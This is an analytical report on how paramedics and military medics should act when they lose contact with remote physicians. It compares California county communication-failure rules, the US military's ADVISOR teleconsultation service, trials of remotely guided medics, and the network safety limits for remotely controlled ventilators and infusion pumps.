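San Diego's base physicians may order a crew to withhold a treatment that the protocol requires and, in extreme cases, may approve an exception to the protocol. When a crew cannot reach a physician, it cannot get permission to treat, and nobody can overrule the protocol.

Several commenters thought the policy addressed the wrong problem. Kahn wrote that the most common reason for a failure was that crews could not get through to an overloaded base hospital. John McCormack wrote that crews used the rule mostly when reports about patients with minor complaints had overloaded the hospitals. According to Kahn, each nurse was already handling three radio channels and at least one telephone. Because the telephone took precedence, a crew calling by phone could force another crew on the radio to repeat its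 report. Kahn read an earlier draft as requiring crews to try every alternative route, which would have meant leaving the patient. The adopted text asks them to use "any" of the routes.

The county has since moved much of this traffic away from base hospitals. The notification pilots that began in March 2026 ended on 2 September, according to *EMS Delivery System Redesign Prehospital Notification Pilot Program Transition* (Koenig and Parr, 2026). Under the countywide pilot that replaced them, crews radio a report of about 30 seconds straight to the receiving hospital, and call a base hospital only for orders, advice and a few required decisions. That should leave base hospitals freer to answer calls from crews who need orders. The communication-failure procedures remain available, according to San Diego County EMS's *Countywide AWARE Direct-to-Receiving Hospital Notification* (2026).

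The county's early count of failures is small. Slides in San Diego County EMS's *P-405 Communications Failure* show 50 forms from 25 June to 10 September 2024, 44 of them from one private ambulance company, Falck. Falck's crews may have lost contact more often or reported it more reliably. Andrew Pederson, another commenter, had predicted that overworked staff would comply poorly. The form covers the incident number, the unit, the approximate location and whether the cause was equipment or busy radio traffic. It does not cover the treatment the crew gave, although documenting treatment is one of the policy's stated purposes. A reviewer has to find that in the patient's record.

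### Yolo: no physician, no physician-only treatment

Yolo's rule takes up one page, Yolo County EMS Agency's *Communication Failure* (2018):

1. The crew tries to reach a hospital physician by voice and cannot establish or keep contact.
2. The crew may start any necessary treatment in the county's protocols that does not require a physician.
3. The crew withholds every treatment that the protocols reserve for a physician's order or contact. There is no exception for a patient who is getting worse.
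4. The paramedic keeps trying to reach the hospital throughout the call, as circumstances permit.
5. On making contact, the paramedic immediately reports to the emergency physician by voice.

The Yolo page has no separate definition of failure, no minimum number of hospitals to try and no special form. Yolo has little need for them because its paramedics gain nothing by declaring a failure. In San Diego, declaring one allows additional treatments, so the county has a reason to check that the failure was real.

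The rule is eight years old but appears to be current. Yolo County EMS Agency's *Table of Contents* (2024) still lists it, and none of the recent memos listed on the agency's web page, updated in September 2026, mentions it in its title.

The effect of the ban depends on which treatments the county reserves for physicians. Yolo's protocol set, which opens with *Acute Cerebrovascular Accident (Stroke)* (2025), lets paramedics treat seizures with midazolam, give adrenaline in cardiac arrest and give tranexamic acid, a clot-preserving drug, to trauma patients in shock, all without calling a physician. Paramedics need a base physician's approval to give the opioid fentanyl to a child under four. If they cannot reach one, a three-year-old with a broken arm can have intravenous paracetamol but not fentanyl, and the protocol rules out its other painkiller, ketorolac, at that age.

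Yolo also puts the label "Base Hospital Orders Required" on inhaled tranexamic acid, which is used for a nosebleed or mouth bleed that will not stop. That wording does not quite match either label in the communication-failure rule, though a cautious paramedic would presumably treat the drug as forbidden. San Diego uses almost the same label for the class of treatments its crews may give when contact fails.

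The two counties' rules are therefore more alike than they look. When a paramedic cannot reach the hospital, both forbid treatments that only a physician can order, and they differ on the class of treatments below that. The counties that really contradict Yolo also allow the physician-only treatments.

### Counties that go further than San Diego

San Luis Obispo is one of them. Its Public Health Department's *Communication Failure* (2017) allows a paramedic to give treatments marked "Base Physician Order Only" if the protocol and the patient's condition call for them and they will prevent imminent deterioration. The county counts a call as a failure if either party cannot hear the other well enough to understand, or if it connects clearly but no specially trained nurse or emergency physician at the hospital is free to take it. San Diego's commenters complained about the second situation.

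Monterey County EMS's *Base Hospital Communication Failure* (2024) is more permissive. It lets paramedics use any advanced procedure they have trained for that is in the county's protocols, if delay may jeopardise the patient's "outcome". The policy's opening paragraph, however, refers to jeopardy to the patient's life. A paramedic whose patient is in severe pain but not in danger could therefore act under the "outcome" wording but not under the opening paragraph.

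| County | Physician-only treatments without contact | Condition for using the extra permission | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yolo | Forbidden | No extra permission | Voice report to a physician |
| San Diego | Forbidden, but crews may give treatments that need only a base hospital order | Delay may jeopardise the patient | Voice report, and a form to the county within 24 hours |
| San Luis Obispo | Allowed | To prevent imminent deterioration | Report within 24 hours, which the ambulance provider and the county review |
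| Monterey | Allowed | Delay may jeopardise the outcome | Voice report, and a form from the paramedic within 24 hours; the base hospital also files a form |

Counties also differ in how they treat the paramedic who acted. Imperial County EMS Agency's *Base Hospital Contact* (2025) allows both nurse-level and physician-level treatments and states that giving them is not a deviation from protocol. The base hospital's medical director must review every report within seven days. San Mateo also allows treatments that normally need a base hospital order, but its EMS agency's *Base Hospital Communications* (2026) requires the paramedic to "be prepared to substantiate" that the decisions were appropriate. A cautious paramedic might therefore withhold a treatment in San Mateo but give it in Imperial.

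### When acting is better than waiting

A simple calculation shows what the counties are disagreeing about. Let *q* be the share of intended actions that a physician would rightly have stopped, *B* the benefit of a right action taken now, and *H* the harm of a wrong one. If the alternative is to do nothing, acting without contact is better on average when

(1 − *q*)*B* > *qH*.

Dividing both sides by *qB* shows that acting is worthwhile only if *H*/*B* is less than (1 − *q*)/*q*. If a physician would have stopped one action in ten, the harm of a wrong action must be less than nine times the benefit of a right one. If a physician would have stopped one in fifty, the limit is 49 times.

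In an example with invented numbers, crews out of contact want to give a treatment to 100 patients. Each patient gains 2 points if the treatment is right and loses 10 if it is wrong. At *q* = 0.1, 90 patients gain a total of 180 points and ten lose a total of 100, for a net gain of 80. At *q* = 0.2, the gain is 160 and the loss is 200, so the crews should hold back. Treating breaks even when one treatment in six is wrong.

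By the same numbers, a county can reasonably require a call when the radio works and waive it when it doesn't. Suppose that *q* is 0.1, that a working call takes three minutes and reduces the patient's benefit by a twentieth, and that the physician catches every mistake. Calling first then yields 171 points, against 80 for going ahead without asking. With no link and no prospect of one, the choice is between 80 points for treating and none for withholding treatment. A treatment can therefore be safe enough to give without a physician when none can be reached, and still warrant a call when one can.

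The formula compares acting now with never acting, although contact may return. If it returns after ten minutes and the patient loses only a fifth of the benefit by waiting, waiting yields 144 of the 180 points with none of the harm, compared with 80 points for acting now. Acting now is then justified at *q* = 0.1 only if the harm is no more than 1.8 times the benefit, rather than nine times. San Diego and Monterey therefore have good reason to ask whether delay would jeopardise the patient, and the distance to the hospital should affect the answer.

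The formula also assumes that the physician only catches mistakes. A physician can also wrongly stop a good treatment, which makes contact worth less than the formula implies, or suggest one the paramedic hadn't considered, which makes it worth more. And the formula puts pain, disability and death on one scale. Some counties will not accept even a small chance that a paramedic kills a patient whom waiting would only have left in pain, however good the average outcome.

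Finally, *q* may change with the rule. Crews allowed to act alone after a failed call have less reason to try hard to get through, and might begin to act in cases where they would previously have doubted their own judgment.

Using a single *q* for a whole class of treatments also hides large differences among them. Pronouncing a death brings the patient no benefit and a mistake would be fatal, so waiting is right at almost any error rate. Shocking a child in a failing heart rhythm has a very large benefit, which is a reason to let the crew act, although crews rarely do it and may get it wrong more often. San Diego puts both in the physician's class and forbids both when the link is down. Fentanyl for a three-year-old is a closer call, because the drug can suppress breathing and its benefit is pain relief during the journey, so Yolo's caution is easier to defend there than it would be for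 the shock.

San Diego used to decide separately which treatments crews could give during a communication failure. San Diego County EMS's 2024 draft of *Communications Failure* strikes out references to two special lists of these treatments, one for adults and one for children, which the county described as obsolete. Reusing the ordinary classes gives crews fewer documents to remember, but whoever marks a treatment as needing a physician when the radio works now also forbids it when the radio fails.

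### Nobody has measured *q*

No published study appears to have examined outcomes for patients whom paramedics treated under a communication-failure rule, or for patients who went without treatment because of one. The nearest evidence is the older research that Rai and colleagues summarised, which found that care by protocol was at least as good as care directed by radio.

That research does not settle the question for these treatments. They still require a call because a medical director decided not to delegate them, so crews may well get them wrong more often.

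*Barriers and facilitators to provide effective pre-hospital trauma care* describes interviews in which ambulance workers in Iran said they had to consult a physician in every case, over a network with dead zones and noisy, crowded lines. They thought many of the calls were unnecessary and the lost time could be critical. The study did not compare their patients with others.

### What a device would need to know about a lost link

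A treatment device that takes orders from a distant physician needs the same kind of rule, but the counties could leave much to a paramedic's common sense. Experimental devices vary in whether they wait for the physician or carry on when contact is lost, and armed forces often list their fallback channels in advance in a PACE plan (primary, alternate, contingency and emergency). Neither the device's design nor a PACE plan settles which treatments the device may give in the meantime. The county rules suggest what somebody has to write down before the device leaves the depot.

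The rule first has to define loss of contact. A paramedic can tell when a voice has become unintelligible, but a device might register a healthy connection because a server is responding, even though the physician has left the room. San Luis Obispo's definition counts an absent clinician as a failure, and a device could apply it by requiring a person to acknowledge its messages. The rule also needs a time limit, because a four-second dropout is no reason to change anything. The limit should be shorter for a drug that acts in a minute than for a slow drip. Orders need a time limit too, since one that arrives ten minutes late may be based on an outdated blood pressure reading.

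The second element is a list of permitted actions. The counties mostly regulate whether a person may *start* a treatment, but a pump may be halfway through one when the link drops. Its list would need separate rules for continuing at the same rate, increasing the rate, starting something new and stopping. Stopping is not always the safest choice. The act-or-wait calculation belongs in this list and should be made for each treatment, as in San Diego's abandoned lists.

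Someone must also decide what replaces the paramedic's judgement that delay would jeopardise the patient. If a medic is present, the device can prompt them for that judgement, but if the medic is busy with another casualty, it can only compare its measurements with a threshold someone chose earlier. That threshold should be stricter than the one for a medic who can see the patient. The medic should be able to stop the device whether or not the link is working.

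The duty to keep trying is the easiest part to automate. Kahn objected that a paramedic cannot work through a list of telephone numbers and look after a patient at the same time, but a device can retry in the background. Many devices retrying at once could crowd the channel, as reports on minor cases did in San Diego, so each would have to space out its attempts and let calls about the sickest patients go first. The device should also alert the medic when the link is down, because a medic who believes that a physician is watching may watch the patient less closely.

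When contact returns, the physician first needs a brief account of what the device gave, how the patient responded and what the device is doing now. The full record can follow. It should include the treatment, which San Diego's form leaves out, and a named person should have to read it by a deadline, such as Imperial's seven days. Orange County EMS Agency's *ALS Treatment Without Base Hospital Contact When Required by Standing Order* gives its coordinator ten days and requires the agency to track such cases over time, which would show whether one device or one valley accounts for most of the failures.

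The reviewing physician could also supply the missing number, *q*. Before learning how the patient fared, the reviewer would record whether they would have stopped each action the device or medic took without contact. San Diego's 50 forms in 78 days amount to roughly 230 a year. If each form covered one treatment that needed an order, which is probably too generous, a *q* of 0.02 would produce about five objections in a year and a *q* of 0.1 about 23. A year of reviews would therefore be enough to tell the two rates apart and decide whether a treatment belongs on the list.

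## The US military's teleconsultation line: a remote expert who advises but does not command

A US military medic far from a hospital can telephone a specialist at any hour through a service called ADVISOR (Advanced Virtual Support for Operational Forces). The specialist makes recommendations, and the medic decides whether to follow them, but in civilian ambulance work the physician on the radio can order or forbid a treatment. A military medic who loses the link therefore keeps the authority to treat without the specialist's advice, so the military's plans for a lost link differ greatly from the county rules in California.

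### From one doctor's phone to thirteen specialties

ADVISOR grew out of a smaller service for special operations forces, who often work in small teams far from any surgeon. In Iraq and Afghanistan the military had built a system for getting casualties to surgeons quickly. Powell, McLeroy and colleagues (2016) warned in *Telemedicine to Reduce Medical Risk in Austere Medical Environments* that newer operations, notably in Africa, were unlikely to have such a system. A medic there might have to keep a critically wounded soldier alive for much longer, which the military calls prolonged field care. Their answer was the Virtual Critical Care Consultation service, or VC3. A medic could reach an intensive-care physician with one telephone call, and could also e-mail photographs, short videos and charts of vital signs to a group of these physicians.

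When testing began in October 2015, the direct line replaced two arrangements that had disappointed medics. A commercial service for travellers put a paramedic between the caller and the doctor, and callers disliked waiting and repeating themselves. The Army's burn centre already had a telephone line, but its large staff did not always know where to send a call about a patient without burns. In an Army announcement, MRDC's *VC3 Project Designed to Improve Patient Outcomes*, Jeremy Pamplin, an Army intensive-care physician who helped to create VC3, described it as a simple, low-cost way to support inexperienced staff.

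*Telemedicine to Reduce Medical Risk in Austere Environments*, a set of slides from June 2017, describes how the teleconsultation line handled unanswered calls. The system tried the first physician on the duty list, then the second, and then sent the caller to the nursing station of the burn centre's intensive-care unit. A recorded message told the caller to ask for a critical-care physician, not a burn surgeon.

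ADVISOR started the same month as a pilot for special operations forces and later opened to the rest of the US military and some allied forces. By May 2021 it had 127 volunteer clinicians covering 13 specialties, with two on call for each specialty, according to Military Health System's *ADVISOR brings support to medical personnel in austere environments* (2021). Many of the clinicians headed departments at military hospitals.

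### How a call runs

The current instructions are in *Telemedicine Guidance in the Deployed Setting* (2023), from the Joint Trauma System, the military body that tracks and improves the care of the wounded. That version was still in force at the end of July 2026, according to the Joint Trauma System's *Clinical Practice Guidelines Index*.

The medic first judges how urgent the question is. Routine questions go through a web portal, and a specialist answers within 24 hours. Anything more urgent goes to the telephone line. The guideline lists signs that call for emergency advice, including an altered mental state and a shock index (heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure) above 1. If the pump is holding the soldier's systolic pressure at 100 and his heart is beating 120 times a minute, his shock index is 1.2, so the medic has a reason to call even though the pressure looks acceptable.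 The signs are only prompts, and the medic may call about any patient. Unlike San Diego's protocols, the guideline does not require a call before any particular treatment.

An emergency call then goes roughly as follows, based on the script in *Teleconsultation in Prolonged Field Care Position Paper* (Vasios, Pamplin and colleagues, 2017).

1. If there is time, the medic sends photographs of the casualty, the vital-signs chart and the available equipment 10 to 15 minutes ahead.
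2. The medic, or a teammate if the medic is busy, tells the ADVISOR operator whether the call is real or for training, names a specialty and gives a call-back number.
3. The medic reads from the script: who is calling, the patient's age and sex, the injury, the hours since it happened, the hours until evacuation, the treatments so far and the specific help needed. One line asks what other consultants have recommended.
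4. The medic reports vital signs and examination findings. The script marks pauses where the expert can ask questions.
5. The expert gives recommendations in order of priority, and the medic notes what to do, what to follow up and what to stop.
6. The medic reads the recommendations back.
7. The expert writes up the consultation and sends the medic a summary.

Photographs of the equipment help keep the remote physician from ordering drugs the medic doesn't have, a problem ambulance crews know well. The guideline recommends image files between half a megabyte and one megabyte. In its examples, a 36-kilobyte photograph of the script transmits easily but is illegible, while a 2.17-megabyte one is readable but slow to send.

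Read-back can reveal a misheard dose but not a finding that the medic missed. The guideline calls advising without examining the casualty the "hardest and most dangerous part" of teleconsultation, since a wrong description can lead to a wrong recommendation. A script would not have made Heilicser's choking patient in the nursing home any easier to diagnose.

Real consultations take three live conversations on average, often with messages in between. The expert may refine or change a recommendation as missing information arrives. Between conversations the medic acts on advice that may be out of date, so the medic needs to be able to reach the expert again.

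Some medics hesitate to call because they expect a specialist to judge them. Prolonged Field Care's *Telemedicine*, a page of advice for special operations medics, recommends a practice call, or preferably a meeting, to build trust before there is a casualty. It also tells medics to give up on a remote-monitoring device that takes more time than it is worth and make an ordinary telephone call instead.

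### Who is responsible for the decision

Under the guideline, the "local caregiver" is responsible for the safety and quality of care. The local caregiver is whoever is looking after the patient and asks for the consultation, even if that person has no medical training. Of the seven separate powers over a patient, the remote expert holds only the power to advise. So if the physician on the soldier's satellite link is an ADVISOR consultant, the medic may stop the pump.

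In practice a medic may find advice hard to refuse. The medic may be a sergeant speaking to the head of a department at a military hospital. The consultant also puts the recommendations in writing, so if the medic departs from them and the patient dies, there is a record that appears to show the medic's mistake. The guideline sets out no procedure for a disagreement. The script helps somewhat, because the medic can challenge a recommendation at the read-back or call another expert and report what the first one advised.

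Vasios and colleagues stress that a teleconsultation does not replace the unit's ordinary reports or a request for evacuation, and ADVISOR does not arrange transport. An expert can tell the medic that a soldier needs surgery tonight, but the medic still has to get a vehicle from the commander. When someone senior wants a report while the medic is treating a patient, Prolonged Field Care suggests that the team leader take a message.

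The guideline also states that advice can "effectively increase scope of practice". Its training examples include a medic managing a severe burn over time, who may have to cut through the stiffened skin to restore circulation, and a surgical team that has to open a skull without a neurosurgeon. The claim is plausible if it means that a guided medic can competently do more. As a legal claim, it would contradict the rule that no physician can enlarge the scope of ambulance staff by radio. The guideline does not purport to change the law and states that it does not define a standard of care.

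In *Telemedicine Improves Performance of a Two-Incision Lower Leg Fasciotomy by Combat Medics*, a trial of remote surgical guidance, the Dutch military researchers Stark, Borger van der Burg and colleagues (2023) noted that legislation does not allow combat medics to perform complex operations that only surgeons and surgical trainees perform in civilian life. They suggested that a specialist watching by video might provide the required supervision. If that supervision is what makes the operation lawful, however, the specialist becomes the person who authorises it. Losing the link would then withdraw permission during the operation, so any such law would have to let the medic finish.

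### PACE plans, down to no network at all

Under the guideline, units should write their PACE plans before deployment. Vasios and colleagues wanted each plan to cover whom to call as well as how, and units to test it with both good and degraded communications. The guideline's example has separate lists for patient care and equipment.

| Step | Patient care | Equipment for reaching the experts |
|---|---|---|
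| Primary | Treat and evacuate as normal; consult if unsure about evacuation, or if a delay exceeds the medic's skills or supplies | Mains power, cable internet, dedicated video equipment |
| Alternate | If one consultation service fails, use the other: the telephone line in place of the web portal, or the reverse | Solar-charged battery, 4G network, mobile phone or tablet |
| Contingency | If neither works, contact a clinician the medic already knows, by phone, radio or e-mail; look for information online | Generator, satellite link, laptop and camera |
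| Emergency | With no communications at all, use unapproved, non-standard local solutions | Batteries, telephone or radio |

The two columns do not match row for row. A unit may combine a power source from one row with a network from another, and the last row of the equipment column still includes a working radio, while the last row of the patient-care column applies when even the radio has failed. In that case the guideline accepts help from local hospitals and "high-risk care by untrained individual" to reach the best possible outcome. It advises units to find out beforehand which hospitals are nearby and to carry manuals and textbooks. Prolonged Field Care lists printed guidelines and drug references for the same purpose.

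This is the opposite of Yolo County's rule, but a Yolo ambulance is usually on its way to a hospital. When a casualty can't be evacuated for two days, withholding treatment may mean death, so even a treatment with a high error rate can be worth trying.

But the military's last row is much vaguer than the county rules. It does not list treatments, specify how ill the patient must be or require a physician's review within a set number of days. It also does not protect the medic afterwards, because a guideline that leaves each user responsible for deciding whether it applies does not give anyone permission.

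For the rows above the last, losing video matters less than one might expect. Weymouth, Thaut and Olson (2018), in *Point of View Telemedicine at Point of Care*, had medics, medical students and junior doctors treat two simulated trauma patients while talking to an emergency physician by radio. In one case the physician also saw live pictures from a helmet camera, and the participants did not know which case. Video made no significant difference to how many interventions they performed or how fast. But only 25 people took part, and the injuries were obvious and of kinds that all of them had recently been trained to treat. The guideline cites preliminary data in which voice alone gave worse results for guiding an unfamiliar procedure. If bandwidth is short, it suggests turning off the expert's own video, which roughly halves the bandwidth needed.

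According to the guideline, recorded consultations could also help to produce decision support software that works without a network, which would add an option besides textbooks to the last row. But the recordings contain only the medic's description, the expert's opinion and, when somebody managed to learn it, the patient's outcome. Software trained on them would reproduce the experts' advice, including their mistakes. The medic could not ask it to reconsider, as an expert can on a second or third call, so its recommendations would deserve less deference than the experts' own.

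### What the service's own figures can prove

*Advanced Virtual Support for Operational Forces* (McLeroy, Kile and colleagues, 2022) reports 156 real calls between 2017 and 2020, or about one a week, far fewer than the Massachusetts ambulance line received. By May 2021 the Military Health System's total had reached 322 consultations, plus 427 for training. The pandemic probably explains part of the rise, since ADVISOR had by then also begun advising military hospitals at home.

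McLeroy and colleagues calculated that the programme saved a net $1,097,027. It cost $909,973, while cancelled or downgraded evacuations saved about $2,007,000, at an average of $87,261 each. At that average, the savings seem to come from about 23 of the 156 calls, or 15 per cent.

According to the guideline, teleconsultation alters evacuation plans in over half of cases, a much higher figure. Both figures could be true, because an expert may also advise a faster evacuation, which saves no money. But the guideline cites three studies, and only one is the ADVISOR review. The others cover a store-and-forward system in Iraq and Syria and a similar system for children in the Pacific, so the proportion may not hold for live calls about combat wounds. To judge whether the changed plans were better, somebody would also have to find out how the patients who stayed behind fared.

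The guideline reports that no one has recorded an adverse outcome from military teleconsultation. Even if somebody had traced all 156 patients and found that the advice had harmed none of them, the true rate of harm could still be about 2 per cent, because at that rate 156 calls in a row would pass without harm about one time in 20. The records are also unlikely to be complete. McLeroy and colleagues worked from forms that the experts and callers filled in after consultations, and the programme monitors what share of these forms is completed. The guideline asks for casualty outcomes only "when available". A wounded soldier may pass through several hospitals in a few days, and a surgeon at the last of them has little reason to connect a complication with a telephone call.

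The guideline acknowledges in the same passage that poor communication leads to long consultations and delayed care, and for a bleeding patient that delay is an adverse outcome.

More than 90 per cent of users surveyed found ADVISOR easy to reach and rated its advice above average or exceptional, according to the Military Health System. But a medic who called because a problem exceeded their training is not well placed to judge whether the advice was right. Pamplin is also an author of the VC3 paper, the ADVISOR review and the guideline, so much of the evidence comes from people who built the service.

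Evidence from outside the military is no stronger. Kim, Groombridge and colleagues (2020), in *Decision Support Capabilities of Telemedicine in Emergency Prehospital Care*, searched seven databases for studies of real emergencies and found only seven that qualified. Remote doctors' diagnoses generally agreed with the hospital's final diagnosis. Kim and colleagues could not determine the effect on patients, partly because services may have picked their most capable staff for the trials.

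### Experiments with guided medics

Simulations can compare medics with and without remote guidance on the same injury. In a trial by Stark and colleagues, 36 special operations combat medics who had never done a fasciotomy performed one on the lower leg of a donated body. In this operation, surgeons cut open the sheath around each of the leg's four tight compartments when swelling inside them cuts off the blood supply. All the medics heard the same short lecture. Half then operated alone, while the other half wore a head-mounted display through which a specialist in another room could watch, talk and draw on the image.

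The guided medics typically opened all four compartments fully, whereas the unguided medics typically opened two of them only partly. Eleven of the 18 unguided medics damaged muscle, compared with two of the 18 guided medics. The specialists rated the guided group as competent and the unguided group as very poor. The guided medics took longer, averaging 19 minutes 39 seconds against 10 minutes 50 seconds for the unguided medics.

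The benefit looks real but is less certain than the trial report suggests. Stark and colleagues enrolled fewer than the 106 participants they had calculated they needed. The specialists who supervised the medics also judged the results and knew who had received help. Three unguided medics and no guided medics damaged veins, a difference for which the report gives a p-value of 0.001 or less. Fisher's exact test, which the team used, gives about 0.23 for those counts, so chance could easily explain the difference. The muscle result remains statistically significant under the same test. The group's earlier feasibility study, *Telemedicine-Guided Two-Incision Lower Leg Fasciotomy Performed by Combat Medics* (2023), had nine participants, and there the guided medics were slightly faster, so whether guidance slows medics may depend on who gives it and how.

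Netzer, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2019), in *Rubrum Coelis*, studied a more urgent problem. Thirty-three Israeli medics with basic training treated a simulated casualty with a pneumothorax, in which air trapped in the chest presses on the lung. The treatment is to push a needle through the chest wall, which medics with this training do not do in Israel. Seventeen were linked to a physician over the internet and 16 worked alone.

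Of the 17 guided medics, 14 (82 per cent) made the diagnosis and 9 (53 per cent) treated the condition successfully, compared with 9 (56 per cent) and 6 (38 per cent) of the 16 unguided medics. Netzer and colleagues report both differences as statistically significant, but a plain comparison of such small counts would not rule out chance. Eight of the guided medics failed to treat the patient properly even with a doctor talking to them. The whole treatment took the guided medics 12 minutes 56 seconds on average, compared with 9 minutes 33 seconds for the others.

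A third trial, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Telementoring during Resource-Limited Patient Care Simulation* (Pamplin, Veazey and colleagues, 2024), tested clinicians with little experience of critical care. Each treated a simulated patient with severe pneumonia and failing lungs, with only a non-medical assistant on site. The 11 clinicians with remote support completed 91 per cent of the expected tasks, compared with 42 per cent for the 12 without it. Nine of the 11 patients in the supported group survived, compared with two of the 12 in the other group. Because the designers decide what kills a simulated patient, the survival figure presumably reflects much of what the task count already measures. Support again slowed one procedure, inserting a chest tube, from about 12 minutes to 22.

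Compartment syndrome develops over hours, so a complete operation is worth nine extra minutes. A patient with a collapsing lung, however, may not have three minutes to spare. The guideline therefore puts lifesaving treatment ahead of calling for help.

### Remote physicians and remote paramedics in Hamburg

Volunteers who respond to disasters in Germany often have only a few months' medical training. In *Telemedicine in Disaster Medicine*, Walter, Weber and colleagues (2026) used a civil-protection exercise in Hamburg in March 2024 to test whether these volunteers' remote adviser has to be a doctor. They followed 151 simulated patients across seven treatment tents over seven and a half hours. One tent had a physician, two had only emergency medical technicians and less trained helpers, and four had a technician with a tablet and body camera who stayed in contact with a remote adviser. The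 adviser was a physician in two of those four tents and an experienced paramedic in the other two.

| | Physician in the tent | Technicians alone | Remote physician | Remote paramedic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicated treatments addressed | 22 of 39 (56%) | 3 of 40 (8%) | 28 of 49 (57%) | 23 of 45 (51%) |
| Patients in pain for whom the team addressed pain relief | 19 of 28 (68%) | 2 of 29 (7%) | 22 of 37 (59%) | 21 of 35 (60%) |
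| Median minutes to first order, without link outages | 9.5 | 4.6 | 6.7 | 8.6 |
| Median minutes to first order, with link outages | 9.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 19.3 |

Remote paramedics came close to remote physicians on treatment, but the study was too small to show that they are equally good. The paramedics also had more help from a mobile team with a physician, which stood by for all four telemedicine tents. The team issued 7 of the 21 pain-relief orders in the remote paramedics' tents and 3 of the 22 in the remote physicians' tents. On their own, the remote paramedics ordered pain relief for 14 of 35 patients (40 per cent) and the remote physicians for 19 of 37 (51 per cent).

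Walter and colleagues' main comparison of speed leaves out periods when the telemedicine system was unavailable. This is reasonable for judging the advisers, but patients still have to wait through outages. With the outages included, the median wait for a remote paramedic's first order more than doubled. One of the study's listed affiliations is the company that supplied the telemedicine app.

The technicians working alone had the fastest first orders but addressed almost none of the treatments. In the case of pain relief, this was because they were not legally allowed to give it on their own. The remote adviser in Hamburg therefore gave permission as well as knowledge, unlike an ADVISOR consultant, who only advises. If the link failed and the mobile team was elsewhere, the technician was in the same position as a paramedic in Yolo County.

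None of these experiments measured how well medics judge when to reject advice. The advisers were competent, and the comparison was with having no adviser. In Hamburg, the researchers counted a treatment as addressed if somebody had either ordered or performed it, so the figures do not show how often the technicians carried out an order. A test of the medic's right to refuse would need some calls in which the expert is wrong, for instance because the blood pressure on the screen is ten minutes old. It would count how often medics follow bad advice and how often they reject good advice. Without such a test, there is evidence for giving medics an adviser but little evidence about who should prevail when the two disagree.

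### Ukraine and the jammed link

The experiments on guided surgery used stable Wi-Fi, and Stark and colleagues called for tests on the connections that soldiers use. In Ukraine both armies jam radio signals, but detailed published accounts of medics consulting distant doctors under jamming seem scarce. Accounts of medics taking on more decisions are easier to find.

John Quinn, a lecturer who has volunteered as a medic in Ukraine, argues that the war's main medical innovations are "new distributions of risk, skill, and authority". In Quinn, Elenberg and Elster (2026), *The Future of Combat Medicine*, he writes that evacuation may be delayed or denied and that Russia has targeted medical staff, so medics and general doctors near the front need to master blood transfusion, ultrasound, prolonged care and some surgical procedures. Quinn wants transfusion decisions made closer to the place of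 injury. His list of innovations includes decision software on smartphones but no remote specialist. He may have left remote specialists out only because he was choosing from the past five years and telemedicine is older, so the omission is weak evidence that consultation has failed in Ukraine.

Jamming undermines a PACE plan more than ordinary breakdowns do because it can disable every radio channel at once. If a medic has a mobile phone, a satellite link and a radio, and each fails one time in five, independent failures would leave the medic with no channel only once in 125 attempts. If a single cause such as broadband jamming accounts for all the failures, the medic is cut off one time in five, no better than with one channel. A plan for Ukraine would need a channel that does not use radio waves, such as a cable from a dugout or a messenger, or else the medic would have to assume early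 on that nobody will answer. Transmitting can also reveal the medic's position to the enemy, which is a reason to keep calls short even when the link works.

Store-and-forward messages suit these conditions better than conversation, because a medic can prepare a chart and a photograph, send them in a brief gap in the jamming and collect the answer in the next. The advice should cover what may happen between messages. An expert with one minute to advise the medic would do better to give the pressure, flow rate or level of confusion at which to stop the pump than to recommend continuing it for now. The medic would then have the expert's reasoning as well as the conclusion, and could apply it to a dressing the expert never saw.

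Quinn expects software to guide treatment by mid-level medics and even by people with no clinical training. Software stored on a phone would keep working when jamming cuts off contact with the remote expert. But an untrained soldier would be much less able than an experienced medic to notice when its advice did not fit the patient.

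## Pumps and ventilators operated from a distance

An adviser on the telephone needs someone at the bedside to carry out the advice. With remote control, a physician changes the settings of a ventilator or infusion pump over a network, and the medic may notice only when the machine starts to work differently. The physician on the soldier's satellite link could start or stop the pump or change its target pressure.

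### How a command reaches the machine

*Safety Considerations of Medical Device Remote Control in the Tele-Critical Care Context* (Zhang, 2024) distinguishes between near-patient and far remote control. A near-patient operator stands outside the room and can see the patient and walk in, while a far operator sees only what the network transmits.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, hospitals wanted remote controls that worked from near the patient, because staff had to put on protective clothing before entering a room to turn a dial. Nihon Kohden OrangeMed's NKV-550 ventilator already had a second control screen on a ten-metre cable. Engineers at Johns Hopkins placed a robot on a ventilator's screen to tap it. In 2020 FDA let manufacturers add remote adjustment to ventilators already on the market without first submitting the change for clearance, according to Goldman's (2023) slides, *Remote control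 of Medical Devices*.

For far control, Zhang, Forti and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic Testing of a Ventilator Remote Control System*, connected the NKV-550 to software from the company DocBox. A change of setting takes roughly this route:

1. The ventilator sends its measurements, settings and alarms by cable to a small computer at the bedside.
2. That computer passes them over the internet to a web page, where the physician sees the numbers and the moving traces of pressure and flow.
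3. The physician chooses a new setting, and the command travels back along the same path.
4. The ventilator's own software decides whether to apply the command.
5. The new setting and the patient's response appear on the web page, which is how the physician knows that the change has happened.

In a similar set-up for an infusion pump, the rate changed three to eight seconds after the operator acted, according to *Towards Safe Medical Device Remote Control in Tele-Critical Care Applications* (2022). If a pump is running at 300 millilitres a minute, an eight-second delay in slowing it gives the patient at most 40 millilitres of unwanted fluid. The larger danger is that the physician sees no change and sends the command again. Repeating "set the rate to 100" does no harm, but repeating "raise the rate by 50" doubles the increase.

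Once a device accepts outside commands, a human or an algorithm could send them, as Goldman (2023) points out in a poster also called *Remote Control of Medical Devices*. *Telemedicine and anaesthesia* summarises a German pilot study in which a computer in Erlangen received brain-wave recordings from 11 surgical patients in Munich, about 200 kilometres away, and adjusted their dose of the anaesthetic propofol. Such a closed-loop system needs the network for every adjustment, unlike a pump with its controller on board.

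### What a bad connection does

Zhang, Aroulmozhi and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability and Safety Testing of a Ventilator Remote Control System*, put a network emulator between the physician's web page and the ventilator and made the connection progressively worse. They judged the system unsafe once any of these limits was passed:

| Network fault | Limit |
|---|---|
| Delay | 500 milliseconds |
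| Variation in delay | 100 milliseconds |
| Lost data | 1 per cent |
| Bandwidth | At least 12 megabits per second |
| Corrupted data | 1 bit in a million |

Beyond these limits the traces froze, lost synchronization with the ventilator or ran backwards, and the connection became unstable. The bandwidth requirement is demanding for a field unit, since a link that fast could carry three of the half-megabyte photographs in the military's teleconsultation guideline every second. Delay is also a problem, because a signal and its reply sent through a geostationary satellite take nearly half a second to cover the distance alone.

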